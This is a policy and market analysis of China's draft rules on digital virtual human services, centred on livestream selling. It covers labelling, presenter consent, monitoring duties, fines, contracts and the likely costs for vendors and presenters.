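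The draft is stricter about children. *网信办拟出台新规 全流程规范数字虚拟人服务* (2026), a report by the state radio channel 中国之声, says companies may not offer minors digital human services that induce them to overspend. A virtual influencer that sells collectible cards to 12-year-olds would be at particular risk of breaking this rule.

The CAC would also prohibit using digital humans to get past face or voice checks. A shop could break this rule without intending fraud. For example, a platform might ask the registered presenter for a face check at midnight, and the night operator might hold up a screen showing the presenter's digital double. The presenter agreed to the double, but the check was meant to confirm that the presenter was there.

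### The label

Article 13 requires a prominent notice containing the characters 数字人. The notice must stay in the area where the digital human appears, from the start of the service onward, and comply with the national rules on labelling AI content. The provider, the user and the platform are all responsible for it.

Livestream sellers already have to remind viewers continuously that a host is artificial, but they can choose the wording. Shenzhen's regulator suggests a phrase meaning "this content is generated by AI", which would not satisfy Article 13 because it lacks the three characters 数字人 ("digital human"). A brand could meet both requirements with "数字人主播，画面由AI生成" ("digital human host, images generated by AI"). If a performer drives the avatar, "数字人主播" would be enough, and saying that AI generated the images might be untrue.

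The change is bigger for recorded video. The labelling measures require a notice in the opening frame and near the player, so the label in the picture can disappear after a moment. Article 13 would require that label to stay in the picture throughout the video.

#### How large is "prominent"?

Article 13 does not specify the notice's size, colour or exact position. It is also unclear whether the "display area" is the whole video window or only the part that the figure occupies. A seller might therefore think the notice can disappear when the picture cuts from the host's face to a close-up of a lipstick while the voice continues, but leaving it on would be safer.

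In a shopping app, comments, coupons and the order button cover parts of a livestream, and they move when the platform updates the app. A label that was easy to see in the vendor's studio could be hidden behind a coupon on a viewer's phone. The draft makes all three companies responsible for the notice but doesn't specify which should fix a hidden label. The simplest solution would be for the platform to put the label in its own interface, above everything else.

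### Data, staff and logs

Article 14 requires providers and users to process data for specific, lawful purposes, obtain it from lawful sources and store it securely. 黄 says that in retail this covers the presenter's modelling data, viewers' comments and voice messages, customer profiles, product information and sales scripts. If a viewer mentions dry skin to get advice about lipstick, the brand should not assume it can add the remark to an advertising profile.

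Article 15 would change more for brands. It would require risk monitoring, warnings, emergency plans, content management and logs, and technology and staff suited to the size of the business. Both software and people would have to review content.

CTILS presents most of the duties in this article as the provider's, but 黄 and Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services* apply them to users too. The second reading is probably right, because Du Cuilan, deputy director of the national internet emergency centre, told 环球网 that users would have the same responsibility as providers for disclosure, content review and emergency response.

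Article 7 of the deep synthesis rules makes the provider mainly responsible for security systems. The draft would require a brand that rents a digital human host to do much of the same work.

The phrase about the size of the business allows some flexibility. A small shop with one host might need one trained person who can switch the stream off, while a chain with 300 simultaneous streams would need a control room. But the draft gives no ratio of supervisors to streams, so it is unclear whether one person may supervise nine.

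Article 15 also requires warnings against addiction, which seem excessive for someone who spends five minutes choosing a lipstick.

Logs would help the brand as well as regulators. Livestream platforms already keep recordings for three years, but the recordings show what a host said and not why. A log of the viewer's question, the product record and the software's reply could show whether a wrong answer came from the brand's database or the vendor's model. The brand would want that evidence if it tried to recover a fine from the vendor.

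### Violations, complaints and contracts

Articles 15, 16 and 20 together would make providers police their customers, as CTILS explains. A provider that discovers illegal activity would have to act promptly, for example by rechecking the customer's identity, issuing a warning, restricting functions or ending the service. If there is a significant risk, it would have to suspend or end the service immediately, deregister the digital human and deal with the effects.

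The provider would also have to set up complaint channels and respond promptly. Mondaq reports that platforms would need convenient ways to appeal, complain and report problems. 陈 adds that platforms would have to review content continuously and stop unlawful material from spreading.

CTILS worries about how these duties fit with the Civil Code, which requires a platform that receives an infringement notice to forward it to the accused user as well as take necessary measures. If a rival complained during Singles' Day that a brand's digital host copied the rival's spokesperson, a vendor worried about "significant risk" might cut off the host at once, even if the complaint was false. The brand might not produce the presenter's consent form until the next morning, after the best sales hours had passed.

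The provider would have to sign agreements with technical supporters and users, covering content security and how they collect, use and store data. 黄 recommends that a contract also state who displays the label, who owns the figure and its voice, who takes the figure offline in an emergency, who supplies logs to investigators and who pays when something goes wrong. 黄 also recommends attaching the presenter's written permission to the main contract so that the vendor can check it.

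### Filing, inspections and fines

Article 21 would require an algorithm filing from providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and from technical supporters. Both already have this duty under the deep synthesis rules, as 解 and colleagues explain. 黄 writes that local CAC offices apply the threshold loosely, which in context seems to mean that they readily require a filing. According to Mondaq, the providers would also need a security assessment.

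Some vendors may also need an ethics review. Separate rules in force since 2 April 2026 require outside experts to examine the development of certain systems that can mobilise public opinion. 段 and colleagues think these rules might cover large-scale virtual hosts and AI opinion leaders. A vendor may be able to skip the expert review if another approval or filing has already covered ethics.

#### When does a brand become a service provider?

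The answer affects whether a brand has to consider a filing of its own. Suppose it uses the same digital host in three places.

When the host presents the brand's lipstick on Douyin, the brand is normally a service user. 黄 says the brand can rely to some extent on the platform's existing licences and account controls.

If the brand then puts the host in its own app to answer product questions, 黄 treats this as a non-commercial information service in principle, but advises the brand to check its website registration, algorithm filing and cybersecurity grading. CTILS goes further and would classify the brand as a provider.

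Finally, the brand lets customers design and publish their own digital make-up artists. It is now clearly offering a digital human service and may need a telecoms licence.

The app is the difficult case. The brand could say it is using the vendor's service to publish information, as it does on Douyin. The CAC could reply that the brand controls the app and serves the public there. But a definition covering every business that informs the public through a digital human would also cover the Douyin livestream and leave almost nobody in the category of user. The final text needs an example or a clearer boundary.

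#### What would a violation cost?

Article 23 concerns inspections, in which companies would have to assist and provide information. Article 24 sets three levels of penalty:

- a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the problem;
- suspension of the service and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, if the company refuses or the case is serious; and
- a fine of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, if the violation endangers people's life or health and causes harm.

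A livestream seller who hides the AI notice already risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and the draft would not increase it. The Administrative Penalty Law also prevents regulators from fining a company twice for the same act. The draft would matter more for recorded videos and social media accounts, because their labelling rules depend on penalties in other laws.

The top level of fines is also comparatively low. If a digital doctor persuades people to stop taking their medicine and they fall ill, the maximum fine under the draft would be 200,000 yuan, which is the minimum under the Advertising Law when the cost of a false advertisement is unknown or obviously too low. Mondaq notes that regulators could impose heavier penalties under other laws, and they probably would in a case like this.

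### Duties by role

| Role | Duty | Article | Compared with earlier rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand or agency (service user) | Get separate consent before using someone's sensitive data to build a figure | 7 | Restatement |
| | Retire the figure when that person withdraws consent | Chapter on rights | New |
| | Avoid false promotion and malicious inducement to spend | 11, 12, 18 | Mostly a restatement |
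| | Keep a 数字人 label on screen | 13 | Stricter for livestreams; new for most of a recorded video |
| | Use data lawfully and store it securely | 14 | Restatement |
| | Monitor risks, provide staff and keep logs | 15 | Stricter |
| Software vendor (service provider) | Keep the label on screen | 13 | Stricter |
| | Monitor risks, provide staff and keep logs | 15 | Mostly a restatement |
| | Act against customers who break the law, if necessary by deregistering a figure | 15, 16, 20 | Stricter |
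| | Handle complaints | 15, 16, 20 | Restatement |
| | Sign agreements on content and data | 15, 16, 20 | New |
| | File the algorithm, if the service meets the threshold | 21 | Restatement |
| Technical supporter | File the algorithm, if the service meets the threshold | 21 | Restatement |
| | Agree content and data duties with the vendor | 15, 16, 20 | New |
| Distribution platform | Keep the label on screen | 13 | Stricter |
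| | Review content, stop unlawful material and handle complaints | Chapter on services | Mostly a restatement |
| All four | Assist with inspections | 23 | Restatement |

### One digital host from contract to broadcast

Suppose the cosmetics brand employs a presenter called Lin and wants Lin's digital double to sell lipstick on Douyin at night. It plans to rent the software from a vendor and run the livestream itself. The brand is the service user under the draft and the room operator under the livestream rules, so it has duties under both.

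The brand first asks for Lin's consent in a document separate from her employment contract. The document explains that the vendor will use her face, voice and gestures to build a digital double that can say new sentences. It limits the double's use to the brand's lipsticks on Douyin for 12 months, and prohibits the vendor from using her data to train other products. Lin should be able to refuse without losing her job, because consent given under that threat would be easy to challenge.

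Before signing with the vendor, the brand checks the vendor's algorithm filing, licences and any registration of its language model. They agree that the vendor will build the label into the video and that the brand will check it on an ordinary phone before each broadcast. Either company may switch off the host in an emergency. If the vendor does so, it must phone the brand's night supervisor immediately.

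The vendor then needs a record of what Lin has permitted. If the brand later wants to use the double to sell sleeping pills, the vendor should refuse, because Lin consented only to its use for lipstick and the advertisement might need official approval.

The brand then runs the technical tests that 黄 recommends, and its staff ask the host 100 awkward questions, such as whether the lipstick cures chapped lips, whether Lin has worn it today and whether a six-year-old can use it. The double must not claim to have worn the lipstick, but it can repeat Lin's opinion if she has tried it and the script makes clear that the opinion is hers.

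During the livestream, the label "数字人主播，画面由AI生成" ("digital human host, visuals generated by AI") appears above the host's head. The seller's details, or a link to them, must also stay on screen. Douyin requires a human supervisor, and the brand's supervisor watches the host's replies, handles comments and can stop the stream.

At 11.40 a viewer asks whether the lipstick is safe for people with a nut allergy. The product record does not mention nuts, but the host says yes. The supervisor interrupts, corrects the answer on air and takes the host offline while staff check the ingredients. Staff contact anyone who bought the lipstick after hearing the wrong answer. The log includes the question, the product record, the reply and the time of the correction.

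Douyin should make the label visible, provide a complaint channel and act if it finds unlawful content. But the brand can't leave all of this to Douyin, because as the room operator it is normally responsible for what the host told the viewer about nuts.

#### A 15-second advertisement

The label is the main change for a recorded advertisement, because the brand doesn't need to manage live comments and staff can approve every word before publication. If Lin's double is visible for all 15 seconds, the 数字人 notice has to be too.

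Lin's original consent covers livestreams, so the brand also needs her permission for advertisements. The brand must also clearly mark the video as an advertisement.

If a brand made 20 versions of a video with different faces, it would need separate consent for each face modelled on a real person and would have to label all 20 videos.

#### A virtual influencer

If the brand invents a character instead of cloning Lin, it may have no one to ask for consent. The brand should keep records of how it designed the face and voice in case someone complains about a resemblance.

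Xiaohongshu's "AI virtual human" tag appears on the account's profile. Article 13 requires a notice where the digital human appears, so the brand would also need one in each video. GDN Online reports that the draft requires prominent labels on all virtual human content, with no exception for characters whose followers already know they are artificial.

If the influencer also builds emotional relationships with followers in private messages, the companion rules apply too.

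#### A cartoon mascot

The draft would probably require the label for a drawn shop assistant with a human face, but not for a talking panda, even if a performer supplies its voice.

Characters such as a lipstick with eyes, arms and a human mouth fall between the two. The draft does not specify how many human features are enough for the rules to apply. Labeling such a character would do the brand little harm, since there is no illusion to ruin. Meeting all the duties in Article 15 would be a greater burden, so the brand still has a reason to ask for clarification.

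#### The presenter withdraws consent

Suppose Lin withdraws her consent after six months. The brand has 140 clips online and has paid her for a year.

The brand should stop the night broadcasts and ask the vendor to retire the double. The word 注销 usually means cancelling an account or registration, so the vendor might think it could close the account and keep the model. That would be risky, because the model contains the data that Lin no longer wants the vendor to use. The brand also can't just change the double's hair and keep using it, since the new figure would still have Lin's voice and gestures.

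It is less clear whether the brand could keep showing clips it made before Lin withdrew her consent. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, withdrawing consent does not make earlier use of the data unlawful. The brand could say that it made the clips while it had permission, but Lin could answer that it is still using her face every time it shows one to a shopper. It would be safer for the brand to take down the clips on its own accounts, and it could ask platforms to remove copies on other accounts.

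A contract can settle some of this in advance. It might require Lin to return half of her annual fee, because the brand used her likeness for only half the year. A penalty of three years' wages would be much harder to defend because it would make her right to withdraw almost useless.

Leaving the company is different from withdrawing consent. If Lin resigns in June, her permission might continue until December, but only if the document says so clearly. Otherwise, she and the brand will probably disagree about whether she agreed as an employee or as an independent licensor.

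### How Beijing would turn duties into tests

The draft Measures use words such as "prominent" and "necessary" but don't specify how an inspector should check compliance. Beijing's draft security standard of May 2026, 北京市市场监督管理局's *信息安全 虚拟数字人安全技术要求*, comes closer to a checklist. The city's public security bureau proposed it. Local standards in China are generally voluntary, but a brand could require its vendor by contract to meet this one.

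| Duty in the draft Measures | What a tester could check under Beijing's draft standard | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to build the figure | Did the person know the purpose, scope and method, and explicitly agree? | The standard requires "explicit" consent, while Article 7 requires separate consent |
| Retiring a figure | Has the company irrecoverably deleted the training, annotation and configuration data, and did a specialist tool find no remains? | Whether this includes videos already online |
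| A prominent label | Does the host have a 数字人 label, and are its position, size and colour clear? | No minimum size |
| Compliance with national labelling rules | Can the tester still extract the hidden label after compression, cropping and noise? | How much compression or cropping |
| Emergency response | Can staff stop or freeze the system with one action? | How quickly it has to stop |
| Content review | Does the company filter the host's output and regularly update its list of sensitive words? | How often |

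The deletion test would be especially useful to Lin. The vendor would have to record what was deleted, when, how and by whom, then check that nobody could recover the data, so a screenshot of a closed account would not be enough. But the test applies when a digital human "stops service", so the final Measures would still need to make clear that withdrawing consent triggers it.

The hidden-label test addresses the loss of labels when videos are copied. If someone films Lin's double on a phone, trims the recording and reposts it, any label in the original file's metadata is lost. Beijing's draft requires the company to embed an invisible mark in the 3D model or the output itself. A mark in the picture is more likely to survive, but the standard does not specify how much of the picture must be left, so the cut could be anything from a narrow strip at the edge to everything but the mouth.

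Before a digital host appears, people would have to inspect every batch of annotated training data and discard any batch that contained unlawful material. The host's clothes would have to suit its role, and the material used for its clothes and background would have to be licensed. A vendor could therefore fail the checks over a copied dress design, even if the host's face and label were legal.

The standard has special requirements for five settings: government services, finance, education, social entertainment and medical assistance. For example, qualified medical staff would have to approve the information that a medical digital human gives. Livestream selling is not among the five, so Lin's double would have to meet only the general requirements. A tester would check its label, filters and off switch, but the standard doesn't specifically require the tester to check whether the price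 is correct or the lipstick is in stock.

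## Who would bear the costs, and how might the market change?

The draft Measures would probably burden small vendors and shops that leave their digital hosts unattended the most. Labeling costs almost nothing, but paying people to watch broadcasts is expensive, and a small business can't spread that expense over thousands of customers. The consent rules would give well-known performers some bargaining power, but ordinary presenters may gain little, because a brand can invent a face instead of licensing one.

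### Where the money would go

Mondaq expects consent, labelling, filing and review to raise compliance costs. Filing should add the least, because existing rules require the licences and filings that 黄 advises retailers to check. The expense would be new mainly for vendors that have ignored those requirements.

Logs are also cheap to store. A host that answers 20 questions an hour for 240 hours a month produces 4,800 exchanges, which would take up less than ten megabytes at two kilobytes each. Finding the right exchange after a complaint would cost more in staff time than storing the logs.

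Consent forms take a lawyer a few hours to draft, but the licence fee is negotiable and the draft rules set no minimum. Replacing a face when its licence ends can also be expensive. A brand that has to remake 140 clips would spend 14,000 yuan if each clip takes an hour to generate, check and repost at 100 yuan an hour. Beijing's draft security standard would add the cost of proving that nobody can recover the old model's data.

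Review staff are the biggest expense. In the earlier example, the digital host cost 14,667 yuan a month, including 12,000 for a supervisor. A shop on a platform that allows unattended hosts pays only 2,667 yuan. If the final rules required one person per stream, that shop's costs would rise more than fivefold. If one person could watch nine streams, they would rise to 4,000 yuan. For a small shop, the number of streams each person can watch matters more than anything else in the draft. Shops on Douyin would be less affected, since Douyin already requires a supervisor.

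#### A small vendor and a large one

Suppose that a small vendor rents digital hosts to 100 shops, while a large platform rents them to 10,000. Apart from the subscription price, the figures are illustrative:

- each shop pays 20,000 yuan a year;
- a reviewer costs 50 yuan an hour, so one post staffed day and night costs 438,000 yuan a year;
- the small vendor needs one such post, while the large platform needs 20 and already staffs ten under existing rules;
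- checking consent papers and handling logs costs 300 yuan per customer; and
- contracts, filings and a complaint system cost the small vendor 150,000 yuan a year and the platform 1.5 million.

| Yearly amount in yuan | Small vendor | Large platform |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription revenue | 2,000,000 | 200,000,000 |
| Additional reviewers | 438,000 | 4,380,000 |
| Consent checks and logs | 30,000 | 3,000,000 |
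| Contracts, filings and complaints | 150,000 | 1,500,000 |
| **Total cost** | **618,000** | **8,880,000** |
| Share of revenue | 31% | 4.4% |
| Cost per customer | 6,180 | 888 |

The small vendor pays seven times as much per customer, mostly because it can't hire a night reviewer for only a fifth of the time. If five small vendors shared one reviewer, each would pay 267,600 yuan in total, or 13% of its revenue, which is still three times the share of revenue that the platform pays.

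The example overstates the costs the draft would add for vendors, because the deep synthesis rules already make them mainly responsible for security. A small vendor that already has a night reviewer would pay only part of the 618,000 yuan. Shops would face the greater change, because they would have to monitor streams that their vendors already monitor. The CAC could remove much of this duplication by letting a shop rely on its vendor's reviewer, as long as the contract names one.

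#### How much would a fine hurt?

The draft's highest fine is 200,000 yuan, for violations that harm life or health. The broadcast by Luo Yonghao's digital double took in that much in orders about every 80 seconds on average. The fine would be about 0.03% of Silicon Intelligence's 2025 revenue.

That fine would be a tenth of a year's revenue for the small vendor in the example. A shop that sells 300,000 yuan of goods a month at a 30% gross margin makes 90,000 yuan in gross profit, so even the 100,000-yuan maximum for other serious violations would be more than it makes in a month. A suspension would hurt a large company more than a fine would, especially in the week of Singles' Day.

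### Should small companies have lighter duties?

The CAC does not appear to have published the comments it received, so most known objections come from lawyers and academics writing under their own names.

Xiangxiang Ma, a partner at the law firm Anjie Broad, argues in the analysis published by CTILS that uniform duties could hold back small and medium-sized platforms, while large ones already have the technology and reviewers. Ma recommends tiers like those in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which bases online platforms' obligations on their user numbers and influence on society.

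Article 15 partly addresses this by allowing for the size of the business, but it sets no ratio of staff to streams, so a cautious small vendor may hire more people than it needs. Small businesses can also cause harm, which is a good argument against basing tiers on size alone. One person with a laptop can clone an actress or create a fake doctor, and the seller of fish-oil sweets did not need a large company to find more than 1,000 buyers. Ma's proposal covers risk as well as size.

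陈, the Nankai University law professor, would also grade the rules by risk. Digital humans used for medical diagnosis or financial transactions would need a licence and a full audit trail. Those used for entertainment or basic customer service would get compliance advice and be supervised during or after use. 陈 does not say where livestream selling belongs. One digital host can sell products with different risks in the same evening, such as lipstick, which seems low-risk, and oxygen concentrators, which do not. Grading by product would handle this better than grading by type of digital human, although the host would have to change category whenever it changed products.

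陈 and Ma disagree more about roles. 陈 considers the division into four groups the draft's greatest strength because it stops companies from blaming each other. Ma argues, in effect, that naming separate groups achieves little if their duties are similar, and suggests that a technical supporter with no direct contact with the public should do less than a service provider. Ma is right about daily work. 陈's principle that whoever actually controls the figure is ultimately responsible helps a regulator decide whom to punish after a false claim, but a brand and its vendor can't use it to decide which of them should pay someone to watch the stream at 3 a.m.

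Ma also wants the rules phased in and reviewed as the technology changes, while Chen wants them adopted soon. The CAC could do both by making labels compulsory at once, since they need little preparation, and giving small businesses six months or a year to arrange monitoring.

#### What performers and consumer advocates want

In March 2026, before the draft rules appeared, more than 20 voice actors at a well-known Chinese dubbing company issued a joint statement against AI voice theft, according to *为数字角色“建档”破解商业化监管溯源难题* (孙天骄, 2026). They prohibited anyone from collecting their voices for AI training without permission, or from generating voices that closely resemble theirs.

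The draft's consent rule meets the first demand better than the second. A vendor might produce a voice similar to an actor's by mixing recordings of other people who had all consented. The actor would then have to find the copy and pay a lawyer.

A register could reduce that cost. In June 2026, a virtual idol called Yuri received China's first "digital artist card" from a pilot scheme in Beijing's economic development zone. The operator had to prove its identity and its rights to the character. Zhang Zizhong, a researcher at Zhejiang University, told 孙天骄 that future files could record whose face and voice a character uses, when the licence expires and whether the character may sell goods. A brand could then check a licence in minutes. But registration would add another cost for small creators, and dishonest sellers would not register.

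Zhang proposes a fuller label for shoppers, stating that the character is virtual and has no real experience of the product, and identifying the operator. This would do more than the words "digital human" to address the false claims of the AI actress who "wore" contact lenses. But a long notice is hard to read on a phone, so a shorter one such as "digital human, has not used this product" might work better.

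### How contracts would move the cost

The brand that operates a livestream is usually the regulator's first target. The brand's contracts can't change whom the regulator fines, but they can let the brand recover the money through an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. 黄 recommends that a vendor's contract provide for compensation, repairs and termination if the vendor breaks its promises. The contract should also guarantee that the source person's permission is genuine and remains valid.

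Suppose a software update removes the label and the brand doesn't correct it, so the regulator fines the brand 100,000 yuan. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's subscription of 20,000 yuan, the brand bears the other 80,000. A higher limit would help only if the vendor had the money. The vendor would also argue that the brand should have noticed the missing label, which is a good reason to agree in advance who checks the label and how often.

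The vendor can also have a claim against the brand. If the brand's database wrongly lists a face cream as nut-free and the host repeats the mistake, the vendor will want the brand to cover any compensation the vendor has to pay.

An agency that signs on a presenter's behalf should promise the brand that the presenter consented. Some agencies hide their digital hosts' income by spreading it among shell companies or inventing production costs, according to *AI短剧、数字人直播等新业态如何纳税*, a Xinhua report on tax (刘开雄, 2026). If a shell company with no assets signs the contract, the brand may win a claim over a false promise and still collect nothing.

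#### Who pays when the presenter withdraws?

A withdrawal of consent is harder to handle, because the presenter has done nothing wrong. Suppose an agency promises a brand that a presenter's permission will last two years, but the presenter withdraws it after one. The brand claims 14,000 yuan from the agency for remaking its clips, and the agency demands the same amount from the presenter. Each contract may look reasonable on its own, but together they charge the presenter for using a right that the law grants for free.

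A fairer arrangement would have the presenter return only the unused part of the fee, as in Lin's case, while the brand and agency share the cost of new clips as a normal business risk. The brand and agency can prepare for this risk more easily than the presenter can, for example by setting aside part of the budget or not building a whole campaign around one face. The final Measures could help by stating that a contract may not penalise withdrawal.

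Without such a rule, a presenter with little money may be afraid to withdraw consent for the use of her likeness. 新周刊's *曾经日入过万的网红职业，被月薪800的AI悄悄顶替* (2026) describes a Hangzhou presenter, called Xiaole in the article, who left her agency at the end of July. Her contract required a payment for leaving early, and the agency withheld more than 20,000 yuan of her wages. The dispute did not involve a digital double, but an agency could treat a presenter who withdraws consent in much the same way.

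### What would change for presenters?

According to 新周刊, mid-ranking presenters in Hangzhou now average less than 20,000 yuan a month. In some product categories, presenters' monthly pay has fallen from 25,000–50,000 yuan to 15,000–20,000. Part-time work pays 100 to 150 yuan an hour, and half that during a trial period.

These figures do not show how much digital hosts contributed to the fall. 新周刊 itself warns against blaming them alone, because viewer numbers are growing more slowly, competition has increased and brands have moved from star presenters to their own livestream rooms. The article gives no source for the pay figures, and its evidence about individual presenters is anecdotal.

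One anecdote contradicts the usual account that digital hosts are used at night. Early in 2026, a brand moved a beauty presenter who earned 20,000 yuan a month from her prime-time slot to the small hours because it wanted to test an AI host in prime time. She left three months later and now helps an agency train digital humans' sales scripts.

The draft rules would create some work for part-time presenters, since someone has to review scripts and watch streams, but it may not pay as well. At the 50 yuan an hour assumed for a supervisor, a presenter who switched jobs would earn between a third and a half of her old hourly rate. If she supervised nine streams, her work would also allow nine shops to do without a human presenter.

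Consent gives presenters bargaining power only if the brand wants them in particular. If Luo Yonghao refuses, the brand loses most of the value of his double, but if an unknown presenter refuses, it can generate an invented face without anyone's permission. The draft makes clones more expensive but not invented hosts, so it might even encourage brands to stop licensing ordinary presenters.

Performers who drive avatars through motion capture are in a weak position too. In the arrangement 刘开雄 describes, the agency owns the character and pays the performer wages or a fee. The performer may spend three years making the character popular and leave with none of its followers. The agency could keep using the character's face, though it would probably need a new voice.

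Presenters whom customers trust have more bargaining power. A skincare presenter with fewer than 100,000 followers told a viewer that she had not used a product and would answer after trying it for two weeks. 新周刊 reports that more than 60% of her customers buy again. A digital host could not honestly make the same promise, whatever licence fee a company paid.

### How platforms reacted to the companion rules

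The AI companion rules offer a recent example of large platforms responding to new obligations. Tencent removed user-made characters from its assistant Yuanbao on 30 June 2026. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao told users on 3 July that its customised agents would go offline on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. Alibaba's Qwen announced the next day that it would disable humanlike and user-made agents on 10 July and its other agent functions on 15 July, according to Wency Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*

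The platforms removed more than the rules appeared to require. They removed tutors and assistants as well as companions, although the rules exempt education and work tools that do not involve continuing emotional interaction. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) reports that people used the characters for language learning and writing. Users also lost work and memories. Doubao let them export their conversations until mid-October, but Qwen warned that conversations on its platform would become inaccessible after the shutdown. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports protests over the lost chat histories.

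Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, attributes Doubao's decision mainly to high compliance costs and uncertain risks. In 宋欣悦 and 温沐夏's *AI拟人化新规正式落地* (2026), he says companies could not tell how much feeling makes an interaction "emotional", so they preferred to close the whole feature. Doubao's notice mentioned only "product function adjustments".

ByteDance and Alibaba were probably also trying to save money. The internet analyst Liu Dingding told Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, that the companies may have wanted to spend less on features with little commercial value. Doubao had just introduced paid functions for office work. However, *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026) reports that Doubao's notice directed users to ByteDance's separate companion app, where the company could presumably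 apply the new safeguards without changing its main product.

#### Why digital hosts are different

Digital hosts make money for platforms. Those on Taobao took orders worth more than 100 million yuan a day during the June 2026 shopping festival, according to *AI数字人，正在给品牌赚“睡后收入”* (李浩, 2026). If Taobao earned a 2% commission, it would make 2 million yuan a day, ten times the draft's maximum fine. Taobao would give up this income only if the legal risk were much greater.

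The risk is also easier to manage than with companion apps, whose users could write almost any character and talk to it in private. A Taobao shop has a registered business behind it, and its host speaks in public about a limited range of products. "Digital human" is also a clearer category than "emotional interaction", although a few cases, such as a talking lipstick, are hard to classify.

The comparison works better for free or very cheap tools that let anyone make a host. Like the companion builders, they bring in little money and leave the provider responsible for what strangers create. If the final rules keep the vague duties on monitoring and "significant risk", large companies may close these tools or offer them only to verified businesses. A small shop would lose its cheapest option even though the rules didn't ban it.

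### What has changed since April?

So far, the draft has not visibly slowed the use of digital hosts. 李浩 reports that Taobao's digital hosts drew more than a billion views during the June festival, up 180% in a year. The phone maker OPPO used one from midnight to 7 a.m., after its human presenters had finished. *当AI接管618，真人直播成为最硬的骨头？* (互联网江湖, 2026) reports that the number of merchants using digital hosts on JD rose about sixfold from a year earlier, and that the hosts took more than 70 million yuan in orders in the first four hours of the festival. In October, the blue book summarised by 格隆汇 still described digital livestreaming as spreading faster.

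These figures come from platforms or the industry, and they are better evidence that shops are trying digital hosts than that shops are making money from them. 互联网江湖 doubts that many brands have done well from digital hosts, since no broadcast has matched Luo's.

Prices have not clearly risen either. In October, 新周刊 found software priced at 800 to 4,000 yuan a month, or 9,600 to 48,000 yuan a year. The earlier industry estimate of 20,000 yuan a year falls within that range. Vendors may be waiting for the final rules before they hire reviewers or change their prices.

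Meanwhile, Douyin introduced its register of authorised faces in June, and Xiaohongshu began tagging virtual human accounts in August. These changes are consistent with the draft but are not good evidence that it influenced the platforms, because the livestream and labelling rules were already in force and the platforms had their own problems with fake celebrities.

If the CAC adopts the draft without lighter duties for small businesses, more small vendors will probably close or become resellers for Baidu, Alibaba or another large company that can include the label, logs and night reviewers in the subscription. 陈 wants compliance built into the software, which would make compliance cheaper for shops but strengthen the companies that can afford to build it. Shared monitoring services could keep some independent vendors in business if the CAC lets one reviewer work for several vendors at once.
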